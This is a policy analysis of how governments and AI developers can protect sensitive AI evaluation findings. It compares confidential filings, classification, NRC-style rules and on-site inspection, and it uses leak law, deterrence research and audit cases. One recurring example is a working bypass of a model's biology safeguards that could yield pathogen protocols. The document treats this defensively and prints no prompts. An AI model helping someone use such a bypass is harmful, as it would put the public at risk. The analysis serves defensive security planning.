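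Section 842(p) fills some of these gaps because it covers anyone who spreads weapons information for a violent purpose, regardless of the information's source or marking. Instructions for a similar bomb appeared online within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The Senate approved a ban that year, but concerns about free speech delayed it, and Congress at first ordered a study instead. The final law passed in 1999.

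The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) divides the law into two offenses. The first is teaching or distributing information about making or using a weapon of mass destruction, with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving such information to a particular person while knowing that they plan to use it for such a crime, even without sharing their intent. The definition of these weapons includes biological agents and toxins, and even partial instructions count. The maximum sentence is 20 years, twice that under section 793.

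In 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Michail Chkhikvishvili, a leader of the extremist group Maniac Murder Cult, to 15 years in prison. He had solicited hate crimes and distributed instructions for making bombs and the poison ricin, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgian National Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison for Soliciting Hate Crimes*. His intent was unusually easy to prove, since he had recruited people to commit violence. The sentence covered both crimes, so it doesn't indicate what a judge would give for distributing the instructions alone.

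The intent requirement excludes many people who might release finding C. Neither offense covers a researcher who posts it because she believes openness helps vaccine developers, or an employee who leaves it on an unprotected website. A person who sells it without asking questions may also escape conviction, unless prosecutors can prove that the seller knew what the buyer planned.

Congress had good reason to require intent, because the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision protects speech that advocates crime unless the speaker intends to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service notes that later decisions seem to leave more room to punish instructions given to particular people for a specific crime. A law that punished publication without requiring intent would be much harder to defend in court. Legislators could more safely penalize people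 who disclose a finding they had agreed to keep secret.

### How rarely the government prosecutes leaks

Long maximum sentences may have little effect if prosecutors seldom use them. Pozen counted roughly a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after the Espionage Act became law, eight of them under President Obama. Of the leaks that intelligence agencies reported to the Justice Department or that officials otherwise documented, fewer than 0.3% led to an indictment. The rate for all leaks is probably lower, because many are never recorded.

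Most leak cases end before an investigation opens. From 2005 to 2009, agencies referred an average of 37 leaks a year to the Justice Department, which investigated about 14% of them. Discipline within agencies also appears to be rare. Pozen cites an audit of 68 Defense Department leak investigations from 1975 to 1982 that found no indication that anyone had lost a position of trust.

These figures are old, and the government has since brought more cases, including the one that sent Jack Teixeira to prison for 15 years. Agencies have also reported more leaks, so more prosecutions don't necessarily mean that a leaker was more likely to be prosecuted. According to The Dispatch's *Our Secrecy Paradox*, intelligence agencies' referrals per year were almost three times higher in the first two years of Trump's first administration than under Obama.

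Pozen thinks officials tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. A senior official can use an anonymous disclosure to test a policy or answer a critic, and strict enforcement would make that harder. The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) disagrees, giving more weight to legal and technological obstacles and to political pressure on elected leaders.

If Pozen is right, the government would probably pursue a leak of finding C much harder than an ordinary leak, because a virus protocol is useless in a policy argument. If instead the main problem is identifying the leaker, trying harder would help less. Finding A is more like the material in Pozen's study. An official who wanted stricter rules for AI companies might leak the news that a model had crossed a threshold, and colleagues who agreed might not look very hard for the source.

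### Whether penalties deter

The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He bases his view of severity on five studies he considers convincing. In an experiment on people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term greatly increased payment. California's "three strikes" law had a moderate effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people who risked its sentence of 25 years or more than in a similar group. The other three studies, one on longer sentences for gun crimes and two on young people who became old enough for adult courts, found no convincing effect on crime.

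Nagin infers that lengthening an already long sentence deters few additional people. Prison still has to be a real possibility, since a trivial penalty wouldn't discourage anyone even if it were certain. Tyler (2024) ranks the factors similarly, with certainty first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, partly because it is hard to measure.

By rough arithmetic, a leaker with a 0.3% chance of serving ten years faces an average of 11 days in prison, while one with a 5% chance of serving one year faces an average of 18 days. A higher chance of being caught can therefore make a law with a shorter sentence the stronger deterrent, even before allowing for Nagin's finding that people respond more to certainty than to severity. However, the 5% is invented and the 0.3% is an indictment rate for known leaks, so neither is the chance of catching someone who leaks a filing.

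Neither Pozen nor Nagin measures that chance for confidential filings. Pozen studied leaks of national security information to the press, and most of Nagin's evidence concerns violent crime, theft and unpaid fines. They don't estimate how many filings leak, how often agencies find the source, or whether staff know the penalty. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, from TRAC, a research organization that tracks federal enforcement, lists two prosecutions under section 1905 partway through fiscal year 2026. So few prosecutions could mean that leaks are rare, that agencies seldom catch anyone, or that prosecutors prefer other charges.

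Nagin's conclusion probably still applies to government employees in one respect. He points out that people can lose their reputation, job and friends from an arrest alone. A virologist with a long career has a lot to lose this way, so a one-year maximum sentence may deter her nearly as well as a ten-year one if she expects to be caught. Neither would do much to deter someone who leaks by accident or plans to leave for a country that won't extradite them.

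Raising the maximum sentence for leaking a filing from one year to five would match the maximum for leaking tax returns and give prosecutors more reason to take a case. But an employee who can copy a filing without leaving a trace has little reason to fear either sentence. The agency can change that without waiting for Congress by recording who opens each filing.

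## Auditing access and responding to a leak

After a leak, investigators need to know who opened a filing, what each person copied and where the copies went. In 2017 the NSA established all of this within days. Reality Winner, a contractor, had printed a classified report on Russian hacking and mailed it to *The Intercept*, and the news site showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. The pages looked folded, which suggested that somebody had carried a printout out of a secure building. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report and one of them, Winner, had been in email contact with the site from her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the article came out.

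The NSA was fortunate to get the leaked copy back. If someone sold finding C (new technical output about a pathogen) privately, investigators would have no pages to examine, so they would have to detect the copying itself.

### Ways to trace a document

The oldest method is document accountability. Each paper copy has a number, each holder signs for it, and somebody regularly counts the copies. Contractors that hold Top Secret papers normally do this count every year. It will reveal a missing copy, but not that someone photographed a page and put it back.

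A computer's access log can record each time a user opens, prints, emails or moves a file. User activity monitoring also alerts security staff to unusual behavior, such as an employee opening 300 files at night. Both require every user to have a separate account. The system's administrators shouldn't be able to edit the log, since Snowden and Teixeira had technical jobs like theirs.

An agency can also give each reader a slightly different copy, with small changes in spacing or wording that identify the reader if the copy appears elsewhere. Retyping the text removes the changes in spacing but not those in wording. Wording changes should stay out of the technical steps of a pathogen protocol, where they could mislead people working on a defense. The agency can also plant a harmless decoy file with a tempting title that nobody needs for their work, so anyone who opens it has probably been browsing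 files without a work reason.

None of these methods can trace a short protocol that a reader has memorized.

### What the CIA could not establish

The CIA had much less information to work with when WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the agency's hacking tools, a collection it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. The system that held the tools had no user activity monitoring and no robust record of server activity. Users shared administrator passwords, so even a good log might have identified only the account, not the person. The system also lacked effective controls on removable drives, and users could access old data indefinitely.

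The task force therefore had to work backward from what WikiLeaks published. It judged that WikiLeaks had all the data from two parts of the system, but probably not a folder of finished tools called Gold. Gold was better protected and hard to remove because of its size, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use. The task force described its conclusions about the scope and timing of the loss as "educated assumptions." It also admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and published nothing, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

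The system had met all the agency's security requirements at the time, so an inspector who checked only for compliance would have passed it. The public learned these details because lawyers introduced the report as evidence in a court case and Senator Wyden then obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

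### Inspecting the holders of classified information

The Air Force inspector general found a similar weakness in Teixeira's unit. Nobody monitored what staff printed, and the night shift could print large amounts of intelligence unsupervised. Some colleagues knew about several suspicious incidents but did not report the full details. The Air National Guard later disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's work to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). Those penalties may encourage other supervisors to report early, but a printing log would have helped even if nobody spoke up.

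Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to inspect their own handling of classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the classification system, also inspects some agencies. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) records only five on-site inspections. Inspectors found errors in 34% of the 161 classified documents they reviewed. The most common error was citing "multiple sources" without listing them. Such errors can keep a document classified for too long, but auditors can learn little from them about who has read it.

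ISOO reviewed five agencies' programs, including the Commerce Department's, and found that only one actively removed people from classified systems when they missed required training. Three organizations and one individual also told ISOO that they had found possibly classified papers outside government control. These reports suggest that agencies' inventories can miss a loss for a long time.

Agencies across the government reported the equivalent of 649 full-time employees working on self-inspection. That is roughly one for every 4,500 people who had access to classified information in 2019, the last year with a published count. Most of them can probably do little more than check samples.

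Contractors get more outside oversight. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees companies on an estimated 90% to 95% of classified federal contracts, so it would probably inspect an AI developer that kept a classified finding on its premises. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA carried out more than 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented 815 violations. According to ExecutiveGov, nearly 60% of the violations were spills of classified information onto unclassified systems, and another 11.5% involved improper storage. GAO also held 12 focus groups with DCSA's regional staff, and every group said that a center meant to reduce their workload was short of staff.

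These figures show that classified material often ends up in the wrong place and that someone checks for it. There is no similar count of violations for confidential filings.

### Who inspects the recipients of filings

California's State Auditor can examine confidential state records and could audit the portal that Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, uses for AI reports. The auditor's *State High-Risk Update* (2022) found that the California Department of Technology was not adequately overseeing information security at entities under the governor's direct authority, a group that should include Cal OES. The auditor's *State High-Risk Audit Program* (2025) still lists information security as a serious statewide problem, as it has been listed since 2013. The list assigns this problem to the Department of Technology and "various agencies" and names Cal OES only in connection with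 water infrastructure, so it does not establish how well the office protects its own files.

Cal OES's *Summary of Progress on the Cal-Secure Multi-Year Horizon Roadmap* (2025) gives statewide figures for entities under the governor, based on audits, security assessments and the entities' own survey answers. Implementation was 91% for log management, 70% for controls on administrators' accounts and 47% for tools to stop data leaving a network. A typical state office may therefore be much better at recording who logged in than at noticing that an employee has emailed a file home. State officials withheld the results for individual entities, so developers can't see whether Cal OES does better than average.

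Oversight is looser for state bodies outside the governor's control. These probably include the Attorney General's office, which could also receive AI reports. Such bodies must send the California Department of Technology independent security assessments, certifications of their own compliance and lists of security gaps, according to the department's *Security Summary Report on Self Certification Compliance 2025* (2026). The department identified 24 such bodies in its next report but received only 15 certifications and 11 assessments (California Department of Technology's *Security Summary Report on Self Certification Compliance 2026* (2026)).

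ISOO also oversees the rules for sensitive unclassified information, which could apply to a filing at CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. By the end of fiscal year 2024, 50% of agencies had finished writing a policy and 41% had finished protecting their information systems, although the deadlines were in 2020 and 2021. Commerce reported that it had finished its policy. Agencies supply these figures themselves, which makes the figures weaker evidence than an inspection.

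Inspectors general, the watchdogs attached to federal agencies, conduct independent evaluations of agency security programs. A 2014 law requires an evaluation every year, and the NARA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Audit of the National Archives and Records Administration's Implementation* (2025) is one example. Evaluators rate each program on a scale where Level 4 counts as effective. The Peace Corps remained at Level 2 in 2026, with weaknesses in nine of the 10 areas reviewed, according to MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains*. But it also satisfied its inspector general that its logging and monitoring were adequate, which closed the last recommendation from a review of three security incidents. An inspector general could check logging and monitoring at CAISI in the same way, whereas a rating for the whole Commerce Department would be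 little help in determining who can open one pathogen report.

The European Court of Auditors, which examines the EU's spending and performance, reported in 2022 that EU bodies overall were not prepared well enough for the cyber threats they faced. The audit predates the European Commission's AI Office, which now receives developers' reports. A 2023 regulation requires EU bodies to assess their own cybersecurity at least every two years.

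None of these reports covers a channel for AI findings. The State Auditor published the latest California assessment three weeks before SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, took effect, and New York and Illinois don't start collecting reports until January 2027. No audit of how CAISI or the AI Office handles developers' findings is widely known, but one may exist, so a developer should ask before filing. An auditor could conduct most of an audit without reading hazardous material, by picking a random filing and asking the agency to list everyone who had opened, copied or received it.

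### Confirming a leak and assessing the damage

If a stranger posts part of what looks like finding C on an internet forum, someone who already has access to the finding should privately compare the post with the original. Publicly confirming that the text is genuine would let an attacker know that the protocol came from a real test, and perhaps that an expert had checked it. Officials can ask the forum to remove the post without saying whether it is accurate, although readers may guess.

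The holder then needs to work out what else was taken. Early assurances can be hard for outsiders to judge. In November 2026, for example, an anonymous source said that a breach of an unclassified intelligence system had not affected classified ones (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Officials need reliable logs from both kinds of system to support such a statement. If the logs are missing, it is safest to assume that the thief took everything they could access. A portal that held 200 filings would then require 200 damage assessments, which might take an agency with few biologists months to finish.

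Agencies must investigate a loss of classified information and tell the agency that classified it. But the information stays classified even after someone publishes it, so officials may be unable to discuss it with engineers or hospital laboratories that lack clearance, even though they can read it online. An agency can declassify the part these people need or share it under the emergency exception for imminent threats to life. Officials who hold a confidential filing can usually warn people more easily, but they may be slower to tell the developer about a leak. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to notify a developer whose report has leaked. A developer that submits findings to CAISI can ask for its agreement to include a deadline for notifying it of a leak, such as 24 hours.

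### What a response can repair

| Leaked finding | First step | Whom to warn | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a model has crossed a capability threshold | Check the model's safeguards | Usually nobody outside the company | Attackers know which model to try |
| B: a working safeguard bypass | Block it, then search past conversations | Other developers, and police if someone has used it | Any hazardous answers that users saved |
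| C: new technical output about a pathogen | Block questions that would help someone use it | Gene-synthesis companies, health laboratories, other developers and security agencies | The information itself |

A leak of Finding A is the easiest to handle. The developer can publish an accurate summary, which would correct exaggerated versions of the result and reveal little beyond what has already leaked. The developer should also watch for a rise in suspicious biology questions.

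For finding B, the developer should act before it knows who leaked the bypass. It can temporarily block all biology questions on the affected model and then build a narrower fix, though the block would inconvenience many legitimate users. Engineers need to test variations on the bypass as well as the exact leaked prompt. The CIA group that lost its hacking tools had not prepared measures to limit the damage if someone exposed them. A developer can avoid that mistake by writing and testing an emergency block before it sends the finding to anyone.

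The developer should also search past conversations, starting from when the flaw first appeared, because someone else may have found it independently. This is possible only if the developer kept the records. If the search shows that a user got a working protocol, the developer has a leak like finding C to deal with, even though it has fixed the flaw. Other developers need a warning because the same bypass may work on their models.

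No response can make finding C secret again once strangers have copied it. Filters can stop models from explaining a difficult step, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for the dangerous sequence. Screening orders will not help much if the leak describes a technique rather than a sequence, or if the buyer finds a supplier that doesn't screen. Health laboratories can prepare a test for the pathogen, and researchers can start developing a treatment or vaccine, which could take months or years.

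Each warning can also spread the finding. A DNA company needs to recognize the sequence but doesn't need the method for growing the virus. Some screening systems compare sequences in encrypted form, so the agency may not have to show the company what it is looking for. A vaccine team will need more detail, and the agency should record exactly what it sends them in case that copy leaks too.

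## Choosing or strengthening a channel for three findings

A government can require background checks, locked storage and criminal penalties without classifying anything. Congress has done some of this for security plans at nuclear plants and for data on chemical accidents. Legislators could borrow from these two regimes to strengthen a confidential filing, but both have gaps that a new law should avoid.

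### Safeguards Information at nuclear plants

Private companies run most American nuclear power plants and therefore hold the plans for guarding them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls these plans Safeguards Information. The category includes alarm layouts, guards' patrol routes, lock combinations and unfixed security weaknesses, unless they are already classified.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Safeguards Information* applies to whoever holds the material, including the company that wrote it. An authorized person marks each document, and no official has to make a classification decision. The rules therefore protect the plant's own copy, whereas the laws on AI filings don't protect the developer's copy.

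Readers must need the information, pass an FBI criminal records check and be "trustworthy and reliable," which the holder normally establishes through a background check. They don't need a security clearance. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Protection of Safeguards Information* (2012), even private citizens who take part in NRC hearings can qualify. Readers don't have to be American citizens, which would help an AI company with foreign engineers. But an FBI check would probably reveal little about an engineer who had recently moved to the United States.

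An unattended document must be kept in a locked security container. Staff can work on it only on a computer that isn't connected to a network unauthorized people use, and they must lock up the removable drive afterward. They can email it with approved encryption or send it by first-class mail in two sealed envelopes, with the marking only on the inner one. Holders may make only the copies they need and must destroy them when they no longer need them. These rules are looser than those for a Top Secret document, which can't be mailed, but much stricter than any that apply to a developer's test records.

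The Atomic Energy Act allows up to two years in prison for willfully breaking these rules, and up to 20 if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The NRC can also fine the company. The act exempts Safeguards Information from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a lower tier called Modified Handling has the same conditions for access but lets holders store the information in an ordinary locked cabinet.

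In 2012 the NRC's inspector general found that managers didn't know how many times people had failed to protect Safeguards Information properly. Employees reported these lapses to one or more of five offices. Four of the offices kept separate records, and the fifth kept none. Many lapses were minor, such as leaving a document on a desk, but managers couldn't look for patterns without a complete list. An audit in 2004 had found that staff of the NRC and the companies sometimes gave the information to unauthorized people.

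The auditors recommended a single contact point for reports and found that the NRC had no guidance on giving outsiders access. Fixes to the system can be slow. In *Status of Recommendations*, Gavrilas answered a March 2021 letter about two recommendations that were still open from a 2013 audit of the NRC's electronic storage for this material.

The plants get regular scrutiny, and the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2024) directs inspectors to check whether a company's system works and prevents unauthorized disclosure. The state AI laws don't provide for comparable inspections of how developers store their biological findings. One weakness of the nuclear rules is that they don't require holders to record each time somebody reads a document.

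Congress could write a similar law for hazardous biological findings, but it would be harder to defend in court. A reactor operator accepts these rules as a condition of its license, and they mostly concern its own guards and fences. AI developers don't need a license, and a rule on pathogen information would restrict what scientists can say about biology. The law would be easier to defend if it covered only a narrow category, such as unpublished output that a qualified biologist had judged usable for a weapon, and excluded scores and general methods.

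### Chemical-accident data in reading rooms

The Clean Air Act requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. The plan includes a worst-case analysis of how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach. People who live nearby have good reason to read the analysis, but it could also help a terrorist choose a target. In the late 1990s, the EPA intended to put these analyses online, which alarmed security officials.

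The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) exempted the analyses from FOIA and required the President to write rules that weighed the risk of terrorism against the benefits of disclosure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) contains the resulting rules, which require at least 50 reading rooms nationwide. EPA (2025) counts 55 at federal facilities.

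A visitor who shows photo identification and signs in can read paper copies for up to 10 plants a month, wherever those plants are. Visitors can also read about any plant whose accident could affect the area where they live or work. They may not take the paper away or copy it mechanically, but the rules don't prohibit handwritten notes. Visitors can publish those notes, because the law's ban on disclosure applies only to officials, government contractors, emergency planners and approved researchers.

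Anyone covered by the ban who willfully breaks it faces a fine but no prison term. Each plant counts as a separate offense, and total fines can't exceed $1 million a year. The usual maximum for an individual is $5,000 per infraction, so it would take 200 plants to reach the limit.

The ban doesn't cover a plan's executive summary. A plant's owner can publish the full analysis, and officials can then share it too. The law protects the analysis only in the format of the plan or the EPA's database, so a local official can lawfully describe the same worst case in different words. A resident who wants to read about a distant plant has to show identification to see one paper copy. Officials normally receive the data electronically and can keep a file on every plant in the state on an office computer, and the rules don't require background checks or secure storage.

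Few people use the reading rooms. In 2022 the EPA estimated that 15 people a year visited the federal and state rooms, and its 2025 estimate was two visits higher. Most of the 55 federal rooms must therefore go a year without a visitor. About 262 people a year used a different service, which tells them whether an address could be within range of an accident. That is what most residents want to know, and the service can tell them without showing them the accident scenarios.

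No leak from a reading room is widely known, but this is weak evidence that the system works, because so few people visit and those who do are free to publish. Private authors have also published the kind of ranking that the law forbids officials to release. Orum and Rushing's *Chemical Security 101* identified the 101 most dangerous chemical facilities and estimated that more than 80 million Americans live within range of at least one. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* notes that restricting information may be the cheapest way to reduce the risk of an attack, but that it also makes owners less accountable.

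| Safeguard | Safeguards Information | Chemical-accident data |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | FBI records check and background check | None |
| Need-to-know | Yes | Officials need an official use, but the public needs no reason |
| Maximum prison term | 2 years, or 20 with intent to harm the US or help a foreign nation | None |
| Storage | Locked container and isolated computer | No standard for officials' copies |
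| Record of readers | Not required for each reading | Sign-in sheets at federal rooms |
| Owner's own copy | Protected | Not protected |

Safeguards Information is the better model for finding C (new technical output about a pathogen), mainly because it protects the company's copy. The reading rooms are more useful for letting people check a document without giving them a copy.

### Inspection without a copy

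A developer with a biological finding can put a summary in a confidential filing, file the full technical record, or ask a federal agency to receive the record as classified information. It can also keep the record and invite an official to inspect it.

For an inspection, the official would visit the developer's office, leave phones and notebooks outside, and read the finding on a computer with no network connection. The official could also question the staff who ran the test. They would take away only a conclusion, such as "the model gave novel and probably correct help with a step that limits weapons programs," and even that may need protection. Illinois will let developers impose similar conditions on private auditors from 2028, so the companies covered by its law should soon have suitable rooms and procedures.

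FOIA applies only to records that an agency has created or obtained, so a requester couldn't get the developer's file from the agency. A thief who broke into the agency wouldn't find it either. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would still require the developer to submit its usual summary to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office.

The main weakness is that the developer controls the evidence. It could leave out the worst transcript when the official visits, or change the file afterwards. To detect later changes, the official can take away a hash, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone edited it. To make omissions harder, the official could choose transcripts at random from the full log and interview testers without their managers. An agency would also need a right to return, or to collect the file in an emergency, because a company in a legal dispute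 might stop cooperating just when the government needed the protocol to prepare a treatment.

### Splitting the report

A developer can report a finding and store the method separately. The report would contain the date, the model, the general kind of danger, whether the developer had fixed the problem, the name of whoever held the method, and a hash of the file containing the method. The method could stay on an offline computer at the developer. If the government owned or controlled the method, and could therefore classify it, the method could instead go to a federal agency with a classified network.

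De Mooy (2026) supports a similar division in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, which criticizes the government's secret framework for reviewing AI models. She accepts that officials should classify some technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She points out that export-control rules have worked this way for decades. The government publishes the thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies know their obligations, but classifies its assessment methods. Her argument concerns what the public should know, but it applies equally to a state official who needs to know that a finding exists but does not need the protocol.

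Someone also has to decide who gets the method. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder," such as a developer, reports a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders," who can include agencies and companies able to reduce the risk. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns about the capability.

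They recommend that Congress name the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements, and that the President or Congress put an agency in charge of each group of defenders. Otherwise a report on a pathogen might reach five agencies that each assume another will act. In their biological example, improvements to an open-source design tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. The government can't recall a tool that people have already downloaded, so it tracks progress and gradually develops countermeasures.

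O'Brien and colleagues also warn about vague definitions. Many of the experts they interviewed thought terms like "dual-use capability" were too imprecise. A company that isn't sure the law protects its report may send nothing. One that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything, and the coordinator could then miss a serious finding among hundreds of trivial ones.

A central coordinator could become an attractive target if it stored every hazardous method in the country. Split reports would largely avoid this risk. The coordinator would receive only the facts, choose the defenders, and ask the developer to send each defender the part they need. The coordinator would have a complete list of findings and their recipients, but someone who stole the list would not get any of the methods.

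A split report can fail if nobody can put the halves together. The person who knows where the method is might leave the company, or the company might go bankrupt. Officials should test the arrangement once a year by asking to see the method at short notice.

### Numbers for comparing the options

We can compare these channels using the leak model applied earlier to lists of readers. Every number in the next table is an assumption. The extra readers include system administrators, and the developer's own readers are the same for every channel.

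| Assumed number | A: a model has crossed a threshold | B: a working safeguard bypass | C: new technical output about a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers at the developer | 300 | 25 | 6 |
| Extra readers, full confidential filing | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Extra readers, classified report | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Extra readers, on-site inspection | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Time the finding needs to stay secret | 1 year | 30 days | 20 years |

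A summary of finding A contains the finding itself, so it adds the same 40 readers as a full filing. A summary of finding B or C leaves out the method, so no additional readers see the method.

The next table shows the chance that at least one reader leaks the finding during that time. The lower figure in each range uses the yearly chance of a leak per person that Grimes estimated from the NSA's PRISM program, and the higher figure uses his estimate from the FBI case.

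| Channel | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary in a confidential filing | 0.14% to 7.7% | Under 0.01% to 0.05% | 0.05% to 2.9% |
| Full confidential filing | 0.14% to 7.7% | Under 0.01% to 0.11% | 0.38% to 20% |
| Classified report | 0.13% to 7.3% | Under 0.01% to 0.08% | 0.21% to 12% |
| On-site inspection | 0.12% to 6.9% | Under 0.01% to 0.06% | 0.07% to 3.8% |

As before, these percentages are not forecasts, and they leave out theft by outsiders and any benefit from vetting. The comparison still shows that the choice of channel makes little difference to insider leaks for A and B but a large difference for C.

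### Finding A: a model has crossed a threshold

Most of the people who could leak finding A work for the developer, where 300 employees know the result. The finding appears in the test report, a memo to the executives who decide whether to release the model, drafts of the public safety report, and the agency's file. Locking the agency's copy in a vault would therefore do little to prevent a leak.

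A summary in a confidential filing is the best choice. Limiting access to people who need to know is the deciding safeguard, but only until the developer publishes the general result. A full filing would be nearly as safe if it contained only the score, the human baseline and the developer's reasoning. Classification would add cost and delay, and officials might struggle to justify it.

The summary leaves regulators dependent on the developer's judgment. If an official doubts its conclusion, inspecting the transcripts on site is better than requesting copies, because the transcripts may contain something like finding C. Regulators should also occasionally inspect developers that say their models have not crossed the threshold, since those developers have an incentive to interpret borderline results favorably.

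### Finding B: a working safeguard bypass

An outside tester may have found the bypass and still have it on a laptop. Engineers paste the prompts into a repair ticket, and then into an automated test that checks whether the flaw has come back. The agency may also have a copy. Even so, a leak by any of these readers is unlikely in only 30 days.

An outsider is much more likely to discover the bypass independently. Assuming a 1% chance of this each day, the total chance over a 30-day repair is about 26%. It would rise to 83% if the developer's engineers had to wait 148 days for clearances before starting. With an assumed chance of 0.1% a day, the figures would be 3% and 16%. Delay is therefore far more dangerous than letting a dozen more people read the finding.

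Need-to-know also decides this case, but mainly as a reason to include people. Whoever finds the bypass should give the developer's repair team the exact prompts on the same day. The developer can file a split report that states that a bypass exists, how serious it is and when a fix should be ready, and keep the prompts within the team. The full filing can wait until after the repair, and an agency that wants to verify the fix can watch engineers run the prompts on the developer's premises.

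If the same bypass works on other companies' models, the coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues propose would be particularly useful, because it could put the developers' repair teams in touch with each other without collecting the prompts itself. Classification makes sense for finding B mainly when the government discovers a flaw in a model that its armed forces use, and even then the people who maintain the model need immediate access.

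### Finding C: new technical output about a pathogen

Over twenty years, readers can change jobs, get into debt or lose track of their notes, so it is important to keep the list of readers short. If a full filing gained five new readers each year after the first, again an assumed number, the estimated probability of a leak would rise from 0.38–20% to 0.76–36%.

Storage probably matters even more. Suppose that each copy on an ordinary office network has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, that each copy on an offline computer in a safe has a 0.1% chance, and that thefts are independent.

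| Copies of the method | Chance of theft over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Full filing: developer and agency, both on ordinary networks | 33% |
| Classified report: agency offline, developer on an ordinary network | 20% |
| Inspection: developer only, on an ordinary network | 18% |
| Inspection: developer only, offline | 2% |
| Classified report: agency only, offline | 2% |

With these numbers, a classified report does little good if the developer leaves its own copy on an office network. Most of the improvement comes from moving that copy offline, which the developer can do without anyone's permission. Before the last two rows of the table apply, the developer also has to find and remove stray copies, such as those in logs and backups, and restrict who can use the model without its filters.

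Secure storage is the deciding factor for finding C. If the government paid for or ran the test, an official should normally classify the method, and the developer should hand over its copy or move it to approved storage. The state or federal filing should include only the fact that the finding exists, described too broadly to give a capable laboratory the idea.

For a private test, the developer should also split the report, keep the method on an offline computer and let one or two officials inspect it. This is better than a full confidential filing in nearly every respect, but it depends on the developer's competence. A start-up with 20 employees, no security staff and an uncertain future is poorly suited to keeping a dangerous method secure for 20 years. It would do better to transfer ownership to a federal agency that can classify the method. Submitting only a summary protects secrecy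 best, but it is not enough for finding C because nobody in government could check the danger or start work on a defense.

### The case for each regime

The best argument for classification is that its rules apply wherever a document goes, whereas an SB 53 report can lose much of its protection when Cal OES forwards it. For a protocol that could start a pandemic, this consistency seems worth considerable inconvenience.

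Classification causes delay and excludes people who could help. These drawbacks matter much more for finding B than for finding C, but they grow for C if someone uses it and thousands of uncleared doctors suddenly need advice. An agency that classifies such a finding should write the unclassified medical guidance at the same time and keep it ready.

Supporters can point out that confidential filings already work for information the government has no power to classify. A developer can send a report, and officials can discuss it with almost anyone who can help. Companies may also be more willing to report to a civilian agency than to an intelligence service, although this is hard to test.

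Vetting and storage for confidential filings are often weak, but the NRC's rules show that legislators could fix much of this without classification. They could require an FBI check, a named list of readers and an isolated computer, and apply the same rules to the developer. People who need to check a finding but don't need a copy could then do so in a reading room or through an inspection. These changes would bring a filing's protection against careless or dishonest insiders fairly close to that of classified material. A determined foreign intelligence service would still find it easier to penetrate a state office than a properly run classified network.

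CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, could adopt some of these measures without a new law by writing them into its agreements with developers.

### A checklist for judging a channel

A developer can ask an agency these questions before it files, and an agency can use them to find weaknesses in its own system. Good answers to the first four are enough for finding A. Finding B needs good answers to the first seven, and finding C needs good answers to all 14. If the agency can't answer a question, the developer should file only the fact and keep the method.

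1. Which law or written agreement protects the report from a records request, and does it still apply if the agency forwards the report?
2. Who can open the report, including contractors and system administrators, and who keeps the list up to date?
3. Will the agency ask the developer before it forwards the report, and what must the next recipient promise?
4. If the report leaks, how many hours will the agency take to tell the developer, and which office collects reports of leaks?
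5. Can the engineers who need to fix the model see the full details on the same day?
6. Can the agency wait for the fix before it collects the method?
7. Who will warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw?
8. Could an official inspect the finding at the developer's office, so that the agency doesn't need a copy?
9. Does every copy of the method stay on a computer with no connection to the internet, including backups and copies that outside testers hold?
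10. Who has checked the background of each reader, and how recently?
11. Does a log record everyone who opens or copies the file, and has someone outside the office tested it in the past year?
12. What is the maximum penalty for an official, a contractor and a later recipient who leaks the finding?
13. Who can still use the model without its filters and get the same answer again?
14. Who decides when secrecy should end, and who will destroy the copies that nobody needs?
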